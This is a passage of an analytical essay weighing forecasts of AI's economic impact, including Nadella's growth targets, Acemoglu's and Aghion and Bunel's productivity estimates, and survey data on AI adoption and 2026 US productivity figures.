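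Nadella thinks the law may limit AI's power more than anything else. Legal systems assume that people own property, have rights and are liable for harm. He said that nobody can deploy a highly capable AI today unless a human takes responsibility for it, and that no society will let a person escape blame by saying "AI did that".

This obstacle is real, but it probably affects fewer uses of AI than he suggests. Courts can already hold a company responsible for its software. In 2024, for instance, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. A company can therefore still use AI, but it has to pay for the mistakes. That hardly matters for tasks like drafting an email, where mistakes cost little. When a mistake could be expensive, as with a refused insurance claim, the company will want a person to check each decision, and that person's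 time limits how much the AI can save.

### Seventy years, or twenty

In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Nadella said that economic growth appeared only after about 70 years of diffusion in the Industrial Revolution, which is close to Crafts's estimate for steam. He argued that even if AI spreads quickly, true growth will not come until people's work changes. He said that what took 70 or perhaps 150 years might now take 20 or 25, and that he would love to compress 200 years of change into 20, "if we're lucky".

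He did not say when the 20 to 25 years begin. If they began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they would end between 2042 and 2047. Amodei expects trillions of dollars in AI revenue much sooner, before 2030, but the two forecasts are compatible because companies could spend trillions on AI well before they had reorganised enough for it to transform growth.

Nadella sounded more hopeful at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said AI would build on cloud computing and mobile phones, "diffuse faster, bend the productivity curve" and bring growth around the world, according to The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026). Building on existing technology could plausibly shorten the lag, because a customer with a phone and an internet connection needs no new equipment to start using AI, but this applies much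 less to reorganising work around it.

At Davos, Nadella also said that a telltale sign of a bubble would be if people talked only about technology firms. *Satya Nadella's biggest AI bubble warning yet* (Angelo, 2026) reports why he expects large companies to struggle. Information usually passes up through departments to the top, but AI lets it reach everyone at once, so the departments may need redesigning. Small companies can design their work around AI from the start. Large ones have the data, customer relationships and know-how, but Nadella warned that they would be "stuck" unless they found a new way to use these to produce things.

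By December 2026 Nadella was putting more weight on cost. In an essay called "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence", he argued that today's models are already capable enough for much everyday office work (Constantin, 2026, *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*). He therefore wanted companies to ask how much intelligence each task is worth. He borrowed the idea from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that each extra search for information brings a smaller return. One of Nadella's examples is a small program that picks from a fixed list of options in milliseconds and decides whether a task needs a large model. An insurer could use one to send a claim for a cracked windscreen straight to payment and save the expensive model for disputed claims.

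Nadella's argument in the essay conflicts with Patel's view that adoption is slow because of what the models cannot do. It also suits Microsoft, which sells tools for choosing between models. But his warning that better AI without wide use would be "a railroad to nowhere" is consistent with what he had been saying since early 2025.

### Is 10% growth a good test?

Some of Nadella's numbers are wrong or inconsistent. He told Patel that rich countries were growing at about 2%, or zero after inflation. The usual figure of about 2% is already adjusted for inflation, so his 5% target would mean growing two and a half times as fast as now. Rich countries also produce roughly 60% of the world's output at market exchange rates, so if they grew by 5%, the rest of the world would have to grow by about 17.5% for global growth to reach 10%. A month later Nadella raised his target for rich countries to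 10%, which he said "may have been the peak of the Industrial Revolution", according to GeekWire.

Britain never came close to Nadella's 10% standard during the Industrial Revolution. Crafts and his fellow economic historian Knick Harley estimated that British output grew by less than 1.5% a year in the last two decades of the 18th century and by just under 2% in the first three of the 19th. Much of this came from a growing population. The Industrial Revolution was important because growth continued for generations, after centuries in which living standards had barely risen. Rich countries already match those growth rates, so they already meet the standard Nadella says he wants, "that Industrial Revolution type of growth".

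Other technology leaders use similar comparisons just as loosely. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told The Guardian in August 2025 that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took a century, ten times faster means a decade. Nadella's hope of fitting 200 years into 20 uses the same factor of ten but gives two decades. Applied to British growth rates, ten times faster would mean almost 20% a year. "Ten times bigger" is harder to check because it has no obvious unit. Elon Musk claimed in September 2026 that AI will double the world economy. That can be measured, but its significance depends on when the doubling happens, because the world economy has been growing by about 3% a year and at that pace would double in 23 years anyway.

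GDP also has weaknesses as a measure of AI's usefulness. It mostly leaves out free services. If a tenant asks a free chatbot to write a letter to her landlord instead of paying a lawyer $200, she is better off, but measured GDP is $200 lower. GDP also responds late, for the reasons behind the productivity J-curve, so weak growth in 2026 would not have shown that AI was failing.

Strong growth would not have settled the matter either. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November. That looks close to Nadella's 5%, but it is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, and the economy actually grew by about 1.1% in those three months. The government had revised the figure upward, partly because of consumer spending and partly because of business investment driven by the AI build-out. A new data centre counts towards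 GDP as soon as a company builds it, whether or not it proves useful. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, a $100 billion rise in annual spending on data centres adds about a third of a percentage point to that year's growth, minus whatever is spent on imported chips. Nadella wanted to exclude this supply-side growth, but his test counts it. Faster growth in output per hour at companies that buy AI would be closer to what he has in mind.

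## What economists estimate from past technologies, and what the data on AI show

Economists usually estimate AI's effect on productivity either by assuming that AI will raise growth about as much as an earlier technology did, or by listing the work AI can do and adding up the savings. Aghion and Bunel (2024) used both methods in *AI and Growth*.

### Borrowing from electricity and computers

Aghion and Bunel expect AI to add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the decade from 2024. After ten years, output per hour would be roughly 8 to 14% higher than without AI. They base this range on two earlier technologies. In Europe, productivity growth rose by 1.3 points, from 1.8% a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1% in 1921–32, as factories reorganised around electricity. In the United States, it rose by 0.8 points, from 1.4% a year in 1984–95 to 2.2% in 1996–2007,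 which they attribute to digital technology.

Both earlier booms ended, with growth falling to 1.4% a year in Europe in 1933–38 and to 1.0% in America in 2008–17. Aghion and Bunel expect the boost from AI to fade too, once the whole economy has adopted it.

The method attributes all of the extra growth to the technology, although other things changed in the same years, such as the American labour market in the 1920s. It is also little help in predicting when the boom will come. Aghion and Bunel put the lag between the invention of electricity and its gains at about thirty years. For AI, they count from the 1990s, when machine learning gained ground on hand-written rules, so the gains are due about now. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would move them to the early 2050s.

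### Adding up tasks

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a much lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used Hulten's theorem, a standard result which implies that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the percentage cut in their cost. For example, if handling insurance claims made up 2% of an economy and AI cut its cost by 10%, TFP would rise by 0.2%.

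In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would meaningfully affect only about 4.6% of tasks within ten years, with an average gain of about 14% on those tasks. Multiplying the two gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. In his paper, he argues that even this may be too high, because the early studies looked at tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

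Behind those two numbers are four inputs. Aghion and Bunel kept the formula but raised three of them:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks that AI could help with | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

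Their result is almost ten times as large, at 0.68 points a year. The first input matters most. If they had kept Acemoglu's 19.9% and changed only the other two, the gain over ten years would have been 2.3%. Their 60% comes from research that compares AI with the abilities a job requires, not with its tasks. That figure is probably too high for this purpose, because a job can require abilities that AI has, such as reading, and still include many tasks that AI cannot do.

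They have a better case for the second change. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, and Acemoglu in effect holds it constant for a decade. Aghion and Bunel assume that the cost of computing falls by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50%. If the cost halved every year, the share would reach about 80%.

Altman's tenfold annual fall in cost would push the share higher, but the share cannot exceed 100%. With Aghion and Bunel's other inputs, that limits the gain to 13.7% over ten years, or under 1.4 points a year. So in this calculation, even free AI would not produce Nadella's 10% growth. AI would have to do many more kinds of work, or save far more on each, to reach that rate.

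*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust the first input in both columns. The researchers surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation and marked which they did and which they used AI for. The researchers compared the answers with several published scores of each occupation's exposure to AI, including one from the research behind Acemoglu's 19.9%. Depending on the score, exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in AI use between occupations. Clerical workers used AI less than the scores predicted, perhaps because of rules on compliance and data privacy.

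Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's are both based on AI as it stood in 2024. The experiments behind their savings figures tested assistants that helped a person with one piece of work, such as answering a customer or writing a report. In November 2025 Anthropic made a similar estimate from 100,000 conversations with its model Claude. It calculated that the models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over a decade. In January 2026 it cut this to about 1 point after allowing for tasks that Claude failed. Anthropic was estimating the value of its own product, and its method depends on sorting conversations into tasks. Bick and colleagues found that such sorting goes wrong because the software usually has no information about the user's occupation. The software classified more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents,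 a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers.

These figures exclude what AI might do for research. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI is more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb made people more productive, but growth slowed again once everyone had it. The dynamo led to further inventions and the microscope to discoveries, so they raised growth for longer. Amodei forecasts that AI will lead to discoveries in biology, as the microscope did, while Acemoglu estimates only a one-time gain in productivity, like the light bulb's.

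### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk about their joint work, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the products that use it, and both from diffusion. For example, a language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Individuals first use the editor to make simple apps, and people adapt what they do to the new possibilities only later.

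Narayanan points out that testing a model does not show whether the products built on it are useful, partly because a model may be able to do a task without doing it reliably. For example, an AI that settles 95 out of 100 insurance claims correctly would score well on a test, but an insurer that cannot tell which five are wrong would still have to check all 100.

In their 2025 essay, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models do not shorten the later stages by much, because people and institutions set the pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, calls it strange that some readers accepted the thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. The argument never relied on models being weak, so the stronger models that followed do not refute it. But this also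 makes the thesis hard to test until companies have had years to reorganise.

### If AI could do most work

Some growth theory gives a very different answer. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, reviews models in which machines replace most or all human labour. Normally, each extra machine adds less output than the last, because there are only so many people to work with them. An insurer that bought each claims handler a second computer would settle hardly any more claims. But if the computers could also do the handlers' work, the insurer could settle twice as many claims by buying twice as many computers.

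An economy like that could grow very fast. As an invented example, suppose that every $100 of computers and robots produces $40 of output a year, that their owners reinvest half of it, and that $10 worth of machines wears out. The stock of machines grows by $10, or 10% a year, and so does output, without any more people. If the machines also did the research that improves them, growth could keep accelerating. Steam, electricity and computers might be poor guides to this kind of growth because they took over some tasks but still needed people for the rest.

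The conclusion depends on machines doing nearly everything. If a product takes ten hours of labour and machines take over nine, each worker can make ten times as much, but output per worker then stops rising until machines can do the last hour of work too. Trammell and Korinek work out what would happen if AI replaced labour, without predicting that it will.

Their premise about whether AI can do the work of its own integration differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's. To redesign how it handles claims, an insurer has to study the current process, connect its old software, test the new system and retrain its staff. If AI can do most of this, complementary investment becomes cheap and quick, and the forty years that factories took to electrify are a poor guide to how long AI will take. If people have to do it, the delay depends on how fast they can learn and agree. AI can already write software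 that connects two systems, but it is much harder to see how AI could settle who is liable for its mistakes, which is the obstacle Nadella stresses.

### How many people and firms use AI

The best evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast comes from an earlier round of the survey that Bick and Blandin run with the economist David Deming. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer 20% after three, the earliest point the researchers could measure.

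However, AI had a much easier first stage. IBM's first personal computer cost at least $1,565 in 1981, whereas anyone with a phone or laptop could try ChatGPT for free. Electricity was harder still, because each city needed a power station and cables, and each building needed wiring, before anyone could use it. AI needs data centres, but the seller builds or rents them, and one data centre can serve customers on several continents. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison with PCs ignores what a PC cost and how many hours people spend using each technology.

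Adoption has kept rising since, reaching 62% in May 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Nearly 90% of users use AI every week but only a quarter use it every day, which suggests that about 15% of adults are daily users.

The largest regular source of data on companies' AI use is a US Census Bureau survey. It goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business answers once every 12 weeks, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The share of businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

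Changes in the survey's wording make the longer-term trend hard to follow. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services". It then widened the question to any business function. In October 2026, because of an executive order, it began to ask about "Super Intelligence", adding that this was formerly known as AI. The new term seems to have made little difference, since the next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%.

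Companies have predicted their own AI adoption well a few months ahead. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of a special supplement to the Census survey, reports that in the winter of 2025–26 firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, and in July it was just under that. A Federal Reserve (2026) note found that firms' plans for the first half of 2025 were similarly accurate.

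Other surveys give very different figures, mostly because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of about 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with the 41% of people who said they used generative AI for work. The Census counts a two-person shop and a chain with 20,000 staff as one business each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights firms by their number of employees, which raises the figure from 18% to 32%. By October 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI.

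### How much they use it

AI companies' own figures are larger but include less detail about how people use AI. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Microsoft estimated that about one person in six worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025.

Bick and colleagues call AI use at work "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use it, but use exceeds 70% in only one occupation in six and in no single task. People who do almost the same work therefore differ widely in whether they use AI. One sign that use will deepen is that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks. The researchers suggest that people make some effort to learn it for one purpose and then find others.

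Companies' use of AI is also narrow. In the Census supplement, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69% of the firms, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

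The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year. That is several times Acemoglu's estimate but below all of Aghion and Bunel's main estimates. The consultancy McKinsey, which sells advice on adopting AI, found more signs of progress in its 2026 survey. In that survey, 44% of respondents reported scaling AI and 37% reported an effect on earnings. Higher earnings at one firm can come at a competitor's expense, so they don't necessarily mean that the economy is more productive.

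### American productivity in 2026

American output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The 3.6% figure in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) is growth in the third quarter alone, expressed as an annual rate.

Productivity growth of 2.1% is no faster than in other recent years. Earlier in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the average for the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019, at 2.2% a year. Growth was slower in the previous cycle, from 2007 to 2019, averaging about 1.5%. Nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI, which we would need to know to work out how much AI has added. The table shows what each estimate would imply for two plausible rates of growth without AI.

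| Estimate | Growth added by AI (points a year) | Total if growth without AI is 1.5% | Total if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | 0.68 | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel, from computing | 0.8 | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Aghion and Bunel, from electricity | 1.3 | 2.8% | 3.3% |

Actual productivity growth of 2.1% fits Acemoglu's estimate if productivity would have grown by 2% without AI, and is close to Aghion and Bunel's task-based estimate if it would have grown by 1.5%. The comparison is rough, because the estimates are for TFP and the official figure is for output per hour. For now, the executives' answers are more consistent with Acemoglu's estimate, because if nine firms in ten had noticed no effect by early 2026, AI probably explains little of the growth up to then. Productivity growth had also sped up before ChatGPT was released, so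 AI cannot be the whole reason for the faster growth since 2019.

Acemoglu predicts an effect too small to see in these statistics. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrected its figures for hours worked and added a new quarter, average growth for the current cycle rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, a change about three times the annual effect he predicts. The effect estimated from electricity would be easier to detect, but that estimate fits the data worst so far, because growth without AI would have to be only 0.8% a year for it to be right. However, the estimate is an average for the decade from 2024, and if AI follows the J-curve, most of the measured gain would come in the later years.
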